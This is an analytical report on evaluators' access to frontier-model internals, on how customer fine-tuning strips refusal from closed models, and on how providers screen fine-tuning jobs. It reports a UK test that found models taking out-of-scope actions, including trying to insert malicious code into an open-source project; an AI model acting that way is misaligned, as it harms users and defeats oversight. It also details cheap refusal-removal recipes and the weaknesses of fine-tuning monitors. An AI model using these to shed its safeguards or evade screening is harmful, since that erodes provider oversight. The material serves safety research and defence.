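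A developer can restrict what evaluators do during a session by approving operations in advance. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators useful internal signals without the raw weights, and a system that controls what data leaves. If the approved operations only read activations, nobody can use them for ablation.

Steering is harder to restrict by operation, because removing a direction for evaluation awareness is the same operation as removing one for refusal, applied to a different vector. The developer could compare each submitted vector with its own estimate of the refusal direction, but Wollschläger and colleagues found that many different directions can control refusal, so this check could miss others. Testing whether the steered model still refuses harmful requests would be more reliable.

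Logging helps a developer investigate misuse, but it can conflict with an evaluator's need to keep test questions secret. If the developer sees the questions, they could end up in its training data and make later scores meaningless. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. The questions and weights both go into a secure enclave, a computing environment whose memory the hardware encrypts. Each side first checks a signed record of the software inside. If one side hides part of its code, the system lets the hidden part call only approved functions that can't send data out.

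They used this design to run private test questions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The protection holds unless the cloud provider and the hardware maker work together to break it. Google owned both the model and the cloud service in this pilot, so the evaluators depended heavily on the hardware maker. The pilot ran benchmark tests rather than ablation or steering. If evaluators did activation research in such an enclave, the developer couldn't check their prompts for misuse and would have to rely more on the list of approved functions.

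Vetting staff lowers the chance of deliberate misuse but doesn't prevent mistakes or stolen passwords. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends combining vetting with multifactor authentication, session logs and credentials that expire automatically.

The developer can also supply a helpful-only model, so evaluators who want to know what a model can do without refusals don't need to ablate refusal themselves. The developer keeps the weights, knows exactly which version the evaluators are using, and doesn't have to expose activations. But Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack, so it needs the same protection as a session in which evaluators can ablate refusal.

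A helpful-only model may still show evaluation awareness, meaning that it detects when it is being tested. It also differs from the model the public will use, so its behavior is a poor guide to whether the released model would deceive people. Evaluators who study deception would still have a reason to ask for activations.

### Proposed access levels and European rules

In a May 2026 paper for RUSI, a British defense and security research institute, Hurel and colleagues rated the security risks of several kinds of access to closed models. They consulted 39 experts and had support from Google. They treat permission to read a model's internals as separate from permission to change them.

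Changing a model's internals was rated the riskiest kind of access. It received high risk ratings for tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, using it for real-world harm and keeping access after authorization ends. Reading internals received high risk ratings only for model theft and accidental exposure.

These categories are too broad to show the risk of activation access alone. The reading category includes weights as well as activations, and its high rating for theft refers to copying of the weights. The category for changing internals includes fine-tuning, which some companies sell to ordinary customers. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They also found no international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models.

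In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (AL) that combine access to the model with information about it and time to test it:

| Level | Some of the model access it adds | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text, raw chains of thought, a helpful-only model, the option to turn off classifiers | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, responses from classifiers | At least 20 business days |
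| AL3 | Full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function | More than 20 business days |

At the lowest access level, evaluators would get a helpful-only model, meaning one that doesn't refuse. They would get full access to activations only at the highest level, AL3. They could then ablate refusal, but they would already have the helpful-only model. The main new risks at AL3 would be leaks of the developer's technology and misuse of other changes to the model.

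Charnock and colleagues think companies can clearly provide AL2 now. They consider AL3 experimental, and wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. Testing periods have also been much shorter than they propose. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

With their access levels, Charnock and colleagues try to interpret the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code agree to give independent evaluators suitable access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues cite 20 business days as the code's standard for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, the code also calls for access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations and to its chains of thought.

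The code mentions activations but doesn't automatically give outside evaluators access to them. Apollo reads the code's section on adequate access for in-house evaluators as covering activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate". Hurel and colleagues read the code's promises to outside evaluators as including access to internal components where appropriate.

Much therefore depends on what counts as "state of the art", a standard that the code uses for evaluations. Charnock and colleagues treated full activation access as going beyond that standard. Four months later, Apollo argued that evaluators need activations to meet it when they test for loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control. Apollo has a good argument about what the tests require, but outside evaluators had little established practice to cite. If regulators accepted Apollo's view, companies would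 find it harder to refuse access to activations.

### Broad access and developers' security concerns

Some researchers want activation access to extend well beyond a few official evaluators. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that American developers are holding back research on how models work by keeping model internals closed. *NNsight and NDIF* points out that most researchers can study internals only in smaller models, although some important abilities appear only in the largest ones.

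A 2026 forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, argues that outside safety researchers should get access comparable to that of a company's employees. The post focuses mostly on using the best models to speed up research. One commenter adds that people who study the models themselves need other tools, including fine-tuning and access to internals. The commenter expects companies to build secure versions of these tools anyway, so that they don't have to trust every employee, and thinks that opening them to a smaller group of outsiders would then add little risk.

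That argument is plausible for access through an API, but it assumes that the company has already made that access secure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports agreement among academics that deeper access allows better outside scrutiny, but also reports that the secure systems companies have put in place fall short of what is possible.

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access to activations. Activations may reveal commercially valuable details of a model, and Meta's LLaMA leaked after the company shared its weights with approved researchers. Developers also need staff to supervise outside access.

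Recent tests show the risks of running a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic traced four incidents to evaluations built by one outside partner, in which a configuration mistake connected Claude to the internet. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in cybersecurity tests. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 122 test runs with misuse filters off. In the most serious incident, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

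None of these incidents involved researchers exporting activations, so they are better evidence for isolating test systems from the internet than for refusing to let evaluators read a model's internals. That isolation would also be important if evaluators ablated refusal in a model that can use tools.

### Which programs grant access today

As of late 2026, no developer of a closed frontier model appears to run a standing program that lets outsiders read the model's activations or steer it with their own vectors. Trask and colleagues write that some evaluators receive weights for work such as probing and steering, but that they tend to have close ties to the developer, for example as employees.

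Anthropic's Beta Steering API came closest to a public program for a closed model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek* reports that accepted developers would get sample code and share their projects with the company. Anthropic called the API experimental and warned that it might discontinue the service.

Official evaluators mostly get text, though sometimes more of it than ordinary customers get. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's list of what the companies provided doesn't include activations. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had full chains of thought for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5.

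Outside testers' access to models without safeguards also varies. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* report that METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions, but that Apollo did not have a version of Claude Fable without strict classifiers for AI research. They also say that companies used to share base models fairly freely but were more reluctant to share helpful-only models.

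Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that turns activations into readable explanations. The company used it on Claude, but the public version works on open models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three outside institutions studied how people use Claude, working with usage data rather than activations.

Researchers can already read and change the activations of open-weight models remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large models on shared computers. Researchers send it code that specifies which activations to read or alter, and it returns the values they marked for saving (*NNsight and NDIF*). Goodfire has offered a commercial service for studying the internals of models such as Llama 3.3 70B. These services save researchers the cost of running a large model, but they add little risk that someone will remove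 a model's refusals, because anyone can already download the weights and edit them.

Outside evaluators of closed models are not guaranteed even basic access. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic had not given AISI the model to test before release, although it had given access to similar American organizations.

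## How customer fine-tuning removes refusal from closed models

Customers who can't read or alter a closed model's activations can still change its weights if the provider sells fine-tuning. In 2023, three research teams used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken or remove refusal in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI is now closing that service, but cloud companies still offer fine-tuning for some closed models.

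### From upload to deployed model

The customer first collects examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, each example had a system prompt, a user message and the answer the customer wanted (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). A company that sorts support emails might upload several hundred emails with the correct label for each. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50, according to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*.

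The customer then chooses a model and a training method, and the provider's servers do the rest. For each example, the training software computes how likely the model was to produce the desired answer, and measures the error as

loss = −ln(p₁) − ln(p₂) − … − ln(pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the answer's first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second token once it had the first, and so on. A token with a probability of 2% adds −ln(0.02) = 3.91 to the loss, while one with a probability of 90% adds only 0.11. Training reduces this loss step by step, usually over several passes through the examples.

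Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* names low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights, as its method, and Google Cloud also offers tuning of this kind. A weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it has about 67 million entries. With 8 columns in B and 8 rows in A, the two together have 131,072 entries, or about 0.2% as many.

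Even an addition this small could exactly reproduce the edit that permanent ablation makes, which is to subtract r(rᵀW) from W. Because r(rᵀW) is one column multiplied by one row, B needs only one column and A only one row. But the customer can't choose B and A directly, because training sets them from the examples.

When training ends, OpenAI tests the new model's behavior. If the model passes the tests, the customer can use it through the API by its ID, like any other model. OpenAI also keeps the versions from the last three passes through the examples, in case an earlier one works better. The customer never receives the original or new weights, or the activations and gradients from training.

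### What the 2023 experiments found

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two other papers describe fine-tuning GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model: *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) and *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023). The table shows the share of test requests that each model answered harmfully.

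| Paper | Model | Training examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 harmful | 6.8% | 94.9% |
| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-4 | 100 harmless | 0.8% | 71.2% |

In each harmful example, Qi and colleagues paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. They tested the trained model on 330 other requests, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage rated 5. Fine-tuning on 10 examples cost less than $0.20.

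The researchers also trained an open-weight model, Llama-2-7b-Chat, on the same examples. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples and to 80.3% with 50. The 10-example training run updated the weights only five times. Keeping GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights private therefore did not make its refusals harder to remove by training.

Zhan and colleagues collected requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service, had a weaker open model answer them, and fine-tuned GPT-4 on the requests and answers. They tested the original and fine-tuned models on 59 requests they had held back from training, and one of the researchers judged the answers without knowing which model had written each. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 56 of the 59, including some that also discouraged the user from acting on them. The original GPT-4 answered four (6.8%), including a request for tax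 advice and one for an article promoting gambling, so its rate on clearly harmful requests was probably lower.

The test requests came from the same sources as the training requests, so 95% is a poor estimate for unfamiliar requests. The team then wrote 16 more complex requests. The trained model answered 10 directly and the other six only after further prompting, which did not work on the original GPT-4.

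The model kept most of its ability even though a weaker model had written its training answers. Its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 37% to 35%. The team estimated that the whole process would cost under $245, mostly for preparing the examples, with about $63 for training.

Pelrine and colleagues write that 15 harmful or 100 harmless examples can remove core safeguards from GPT-4. The two sets of examples had quite different effects. The 15 harmful examples taught the model to give hostile and conspiratorial answers about one politician. This failure is serious but narrow, and it doesn't show that 15 examples would make GPT-4 comply with harmful requests in general.

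Training on the 100 harmless examples had a general effect. The team measured it on 520 harmful requests, but added a prompting aid that made the trained models more likely to comply. The original GPT-4 kept refusing even with the aid. Another GPT-4 model that the team had trained on harmless data gave harmful answers to 80.8% of the requests with the aid and only 3.5% without it. Part of the training's effect was therefore to make GPT-4 much easier to jailbreak, and a user who asked for something harmful without the aid might still have been refused.

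For the same reason, percentages from different papers aren't comparable. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 63.7% of requests in Pelrine and colleagues' test and 1.8% in Qi and colleagues' test.

Zhan and colleagues worked as part of a testing effort with OpenAI, and Qi and colleagues sent OpenAI their results before publishing. OpenAI added protections, and by the time Pelrine and colleagues ran their experiments, it was rejecting openly harmful training sets for GPT-4. But research in 2025 found that fine-tuning could still remove safeguards from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models.

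### Why a few examples can change so much

Removing refusal takes less training than teaching a model a new task, because the model can usually already write the answer and the examples only have to make it start answering instead of declining. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by Qi's team, draws the same conclusion because the trained models complied with kinds of requests that were not in the training data. Microsoft tells its customers that 10 examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses, which is reasonable advice for teaching a new task but less so for removing refusal.

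The arithmetic of training also helps explain it. For each token in an example answer, the loss pushes that token's raw score upward with a strength of

1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gives the token. If a model that nearly always refuses gives the first token of a compliant answer a 2% chance, the push is 0.98. For a token it already gives a 90% chance, the push is 0.10. An example that contradicts the model's safety training therefore changes the weights much more than an example of something the model already does.

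A moderate change in scores can then have a large effect on behavior. Imagine that the model's first token either begins a refusal or begins an answer, and let the gap be the refusal score minus the answer score. The chance of an answer is

1 / (1 + e^gap)

With a gap of 3.89, the model has a 2% chance of answering. If training reduces the gap by 5, to −1.11, the chance rises to 75%. A different request that was not in the training data, and that the model originally answered 0.5% of the time, has a gap of 5.29. If the same reduction carries over in full, the chance of an answer to that request rises to 43%.

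Fine-tuning that reduces refusal of requests about fraud may also reduce refusal of requests about weapons, depending on how much the two kinds of request have in common inside the model. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in open models is a reason to expect that they share a lot. This also fits Labunets' explanation of why refusal is so concentrated, which is that refusals all open with the same words, so training only has to make those words less likely.

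Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes only fairly superficial changes to a model. Pelrine and colleagues cite a similar proposal, by Jain and colleagues, that fine-tuning puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities mostly intact. On this view, a customer's training replaces the wrapper that safety training added.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI could check them in GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, because that would have required reading activations before and after training. The change also does not spread evenly across requests, since Zhan and colleagues' model at first refused six of the requests it was given.

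### How harmless training weakens refusal

A customer can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own system prompt. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly.

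Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for why fine-tuning weakens refusal. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier training as it learns something new. The training loss depends only on the customer's examples, so if none of them contains a refusal, it doesn't penalize changes that damage refusal. The other is that helpfulness and caution conflict, so training on examples in which every request gets a helpful answer makes the model more likely to answer requests of any kind.

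Fine-tuning weakened refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals, in both models and with every dataset tested. Qi and colleagues suspect that the original safety training covered these subjects less thoroughly, but they say the pretraining data could also be the cause.

Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always weaken refusal. When Pelrine and colleagues trained GPT-4 on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, its rate of harmful answers rose only from 0.8% to 1.3%, whereas 100 harmless examples from a different collection raised it to 71.2%. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Results from one model are also a poor guide to another, since GPT-3.5 lost much of its refusal behavior when the same team trained it on the same Alpaca examples.

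Customers can reduce the loss of refusal by including some refusals in their training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still more than three times the rate before fine-tuning. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, so adding more didn't help.

Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to make a tutoring chatbot for high school students. The company may assume that the model is still as safe as the original and test it only on schoolwork. Students could then get harmful answers that the company hadn't tested for. Because customers can remove refusal by accident, the provider can't infer that a customer is malicious just from the fact that their fine-tuned model no longer refuses.

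### Who still offers fine-tuning of closed models

OpenAI is ending the service that the 2023 experiments used. According to OpenAI, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job have been unable to create one since 7 May 2026. On 2 July, it cut off organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027.

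Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a version that a customer trains on the last possible day will run for little more than a week.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning."

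Three other companies offered fine-tuning of closed models during 2026:

| Provider | Closed models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generally available since 20 November 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini, and GPT-5 for selected customers | As listed in May 2026 |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Claude 3 Haiku and several of Amazon's Nova models | As listed in July 2026 |

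The most recent of these models is Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce full support for tuning it on the platform that replaced Vertex AI. Earlier in the year, Google Cloud offered tuning previews for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* says that the separate Gemini API has had no model to fine-tune since May 2025, although the company plans to bring the feature back.

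Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud and sets its own retirement dates for them. As of mid-2026, it planned to retire the GPT-4.1 family on 14 October, three months before OpenAI. But *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February post on Microsoft's developer blog, gave current customers more time to train GPT-4o models. Microsoft also lets customers keep using some fine-tuned models after it retires the original model.

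Amazon has offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's models through Bedrock, its platform for hosted models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. In July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. The model dates from March 2024 and was close to retirement, so customers may no longer be able to fine-tune it.

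None of these lists includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or a Gemini 4 model. The listed models are older or smaller, which limits what an attacker could gain. The gap may be small for Google, though, because Gemini 3.8 Flash is only one generation behind, and the 2023 results are weak evidence of how well its refusals would withstand fine-tuning.

Customers can also now choose from more kinds of training. In 2023, OpenAI's customers could upload example answers and choose the number of passes over them. Google Cloud now also supports reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to each prompt and training favors those that score best under rules the customer supplies, so the customer doesn't have to write any answers. The three 2023 papers tested only training on example answers, so they don't show how reinforcement learning affects refusal.

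### How fine-tuning compares with ablation

The two routes differ mainly in how much control the provider keeps.

| | Ablating a stolen model | Fine-tuning through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The weights | An account that can create training jobs |
| Cost | About $10 of computing for a large model, plus the cost of the theft | Under $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and under $245 for GPT-4 in 2023 |
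| What the provider sees | Nothing | The training examples, the new model and the requests it receives |
| Safeguards around the model | None | Whatever the provider runs |
| Can the provider withdraw the result? | No | Yes |

Access matters far more than computing cost. Stealing the weights may take the resources of a criminal group or a state, while a fine-tuning customer needs only an account and a set of examples, so many more people can use fine-tuning wherever a company offers it. If a developer let evaluators ablate a model on its own servers, ablation would be closer to fine-tuning in the last three rows of the table, because the developer would still run the model.

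Unlike ablation, the most direct fine-tuning attacks need examples of harmful answers, but fine-tuning can add behaviors as well as remove them. Fine-tuning on the 15 examples about a politician added a behavior that GPT-4 had not shown before. Customers can also use fine-tuning to make a model better at a task, which is what companies sell it for.

According to the Stanford HAI brief, fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models much closer to those of open ones, and the safeguards in a closed model are just as easy and cheap to get around. The experiments support this for refusals in the weights. The argument is less convincing for overall risk, because the provider can still monitor a fine-tuned closed model and switch it off. How much this reduces the risk depends on whether the provider notices a problem.

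A fine-tuned model can also become unavailable when nobody has noticed a problem with it. When OpenAI retires a model, it also retires the fine-tuned versions. AWS restricts further training once it marks a model as "Legacy", and requests to the model fail after its final date unless the customer has a private arrangement. Microsoft deletes a fine-tuned model's deployment if nobody uses it for 15 days, although the customer can deploy the model again.

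After a provider switches off a fine-tuned model, the customer still has the training examples and every answer the model gave, and can upload those examples to another provider or use them to fine-tune an open-weight model.

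## How providers monitor fine-tuning jobs and how well it works

A provider that sells fine-tuning can check a job when the customer uploads the data, during training, when the new model is finished, and while people use the model. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all publicly described some of their checks. These checks can stop openly harmful training data, but they also block some legitimate customers, and researchers have built harmful jobs that passed OpenAI's checks.

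### Screening the uploaded data

Microsoft's software rates the uploaded examples for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm before training starts. The job fails if the software finds harmful content above a set severity. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the customer then gets a message naming the categories and isn't charged. Microsoft's blog post *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024) gave two reasons for the check when the company introduced it in May 2024. Customers worried that fine-tuning would remove safety behavior by accident, and Microsoft wanted to stop people from removing it on purpose.

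OpenAI also screens training files. According to an error message that a customer posted in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on the company's developer forum, OpenAI rejects a file if too many of its examples violate the company's usage policies or if the file is meant to produce outputs that violate them.

Amazon applies the model developer's rules as well as its own. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error that customers fine-tuning Claude on Bedrock see when automated tests find material that may break Anthropic's license terms. Amazon tells them to make sure their data complies with Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the error persists.

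A provider has to decide how many flagged examples to tolerate. If a screener wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless examples, it will flag about 50 in a harmless file of 10,000 examples, so the provider can't reject every file that contains a flagged example. But ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so the provider can't ignore a small number of flags either.

A moderation model can also flag the wrong examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran several harmful training sets through OpenAI's public moderation model, which rates text for harmful content. It flagged nothing in most of them, but it flagged 10.75% of a public collection of ordinary assistant answers, including a passage musing about death. One harmful set consisted mostly of examples from that collection, and none of the examples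 flagged in it were the harmful ones.

Screening examples one at a time cannot catch every harmful fine-tuning job, however good the screening is, because every example in such a job can be harmless by itself. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) show this in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*.

### Limits on training

Providers also control which training settings customers can change. Microsoft lets them set the number of passes over the data, the batch size (the number of examples processed per weight update, up to 256) and a multiplier for the size of each update. Google Cloud's *Tuning API* lets them set the number of passes, the size of the updates and the size of the adapter, the small set of added weights that training changes.

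These limits do little to protect refusal, since even the ten examples that Qi and colleagues used meet OpenAI's and Microsoft's minimum.

Microsoft also requires an owner's role, or a custom role with the same permission, to deploy a fine-tuned model, though an ordinary user in the customer's organization can train one. This helps against a careless or malicious employee, but not against a malicious customer.

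A provider could also intervene in the training. Egler and colleagues cite research on adding safety examples to the customer's data, removing problematic examples, and steering activations away from unwanted concepts. In Qi and colleagues' experiment with harmless data, however, adding refusals prevented less than half of the increase in harmful answers.

### Tests of the finished model

OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, which include hate, threatening harassment, instructions for self-harm, violence and advice on committing illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds, but they presumably allow some failures, since even the original models sometimes answer harmful requests.

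A customer's log from February 2026, posted in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, shows the steps in one fine-tuning job. OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds and trained a GPT-4.1 mini model for about 47 minutes. It began testing the model against its usage policies only after creating it. One test was named "refusals_v3", so OpenAI probably checks directly whether a fine-tuned model still refuses.

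Microsoft's software holds a simulated conversation with the finished model and rates the answers in the same four categories as the training data. If the model gives harmful answers too often, the customer can't deploy it and doesn't pay for the training. Customers can't change the thresholds. If a customer pauses a job, Microsoft makes the partly trained model available only after it has also gone through safety evaluations.

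Microsoft keeps only the final result of these evaluations, which is whether the model can be deployed. This protects customers' data but probably makes it harder to notice when several failed jobs are similar.

A more basic weakness of standard tests is that they use the same questions for every model. The harmful models that Egler and colleagues trained looked relatively safe when tested this way. Most of the harm appeared only when the researchers adapted the questions to what each model had learned. A tester therefore needs to look at the training data before deciding what to ask.

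### Monitoring in use

Once a fine-tuned model is in use, the provider can screen its traffic. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that block harmful output from Gemini models without directly influencing how the models behave. These filters can therefore still work on a model that no longer refuses. Customers can adjust some of them but not others.

AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* explains that automated systems look for abuse of customized Nova models. If they find a possible violation, AWS may ask the customer how they are using the service, and it may suspend customers who don't respond or won't comply.

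Providers have reason to keep monitoring a fine-tuned model after it passes its tests, because a single check rarely covers everything. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, divides attacks and defenses by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. It reports that defenses for one stage rarely worked against attacks at another, though it tested research methods on open models rather than the companies' own checks.

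### Legitimate jobs that providers block

Developers often complain that the checks stop harmless jobs. In the OpenAI forum thread *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 wrote that OpenAI had blocked a $500 job for "harassment", although the data taught the model a specialized programming language. OpenAI's support system later replied that OpenAI had not charged for the failed job. The forum also lists a 2025 thread about a reinforcement fine-tuning job on mathematics problems that failed for safety policy reasons.

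Other customers got different results from the same data. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, one reported that a model failed OpenAI's tests after an earlier model trained with the same data and settings had passed. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, another customer ran two jobs at once that used the same data and differed only in a formatting label, but one finished and the other failed moderation.

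Customers can also struggle to find out what is wrong with a rejected file. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer had checked every example with OpenAI's public moderation model at a very sensitive setting, and it flagged nothing. OpenAI also accepted the same file for fine-tuning GPT-3.5. It evidently screens files for its newer models with something stricter than, or different from, the public tool.

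In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, wguo6358 complained that OpenAI kept rejecting pictures of industrial sites. A person who appeared to work for OpenAI replied that the company had at first kept its error messages vague to prevent abuse, and acknowledged that the moderation system sometimes blocks images incorrectly. A precise message helps an honest customer fix a file, but it would also help an attacker work out what the system blocks.

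Customers in that thread gave very different error rates for images. One counted about 100 wrong flags in 22,000, or 0.5%, while another put the rate at almost 80%. Some of these flags were correct. OpenAI did not allow most customers to train on pictures of people, including cartoons, and wguo6358 found that some of the industrial photographs accidentally included faces.

Data checks can block customers who train models to detect harmful content, because their data has to contain examples of it. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, several such customers report that OpenAI rejected their files even after they had filtered them. Ayala (2025) describes a similar problem with Microsoft's service in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*. Ayala's organization had permission to modify the content filters on deployed models, but the data check still stopped it from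 training its classifier because of violent content.

Providers can get around this by approving customers individually. OpenAI let customers with a high enough trust level train on images of people. *Teaching models to forget* describes how Amazon gives approved customers an adapter that makes Nova less likely to decline requests in agreed policy areas. The provider then knows who has the less restricted model and why.

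Technical faults can also stop jobs. The model in the February 2026 log failed after three attempts at the refusal test because of an internal error, not a policy violation. Several other customers reported the same fault within days, some with completely different datasets.

These reports don't give an overall false positive rate, because people whose jobs succeed have little reason to post and outsiders can't inspect most of the files. The reports that identical data got different results are stronger evidence that the checks are unreliable than a customer's opinion that a file is clean.

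### An AI auditor that investigates each job

Egler and colleagues tried a more thorough approach, in which an AI agent investigates a fine-tuning job before the provider deploys the model. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4 (a 2025 model), could read training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, question the original and fine-tuned models side by side, run code, and test either model on 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt those requests to what it had found in the data.

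For example, an auditing agent might notice an unusual instruction throughout the training data. It can then send the original and fine-tuned models a harmful request with that instruction. If the original model refuses and the fine-tuned one complies, the training probably caused the change. At the end of the audit, the agent gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider treats any job at or above a chosen score as adversarial.

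The researchers trained eight adversarial and five benign models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All the adversarial jobs had passed the existing checks. To catch some of them, an auditor had to find a few harmful examples in a large dataset. To catch others, it had to recognize encoded text, include a phrase from the training data in its test questions, or notice bad behavior on subjects the data didn't cover. The data for one job contained no visible sign of harm.

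The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, which gives 160 adversarial and 100 benign audits per set. The table shows the share of adversarial audits that the agent scored as adversarial at three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
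| Data and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questioning and standard requests | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questioning and summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questioning and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questioning, adapted requests and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, with code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With the full set of tools, the agent detected 56.2% of adversarial jobs at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 23.1% when it could see only the data. It detected all eight jobs at least some of the time, but did worst on the one whose data gave no visible sign of harm. Summaries allowed it to find harmful examples scattered through a large dataset.

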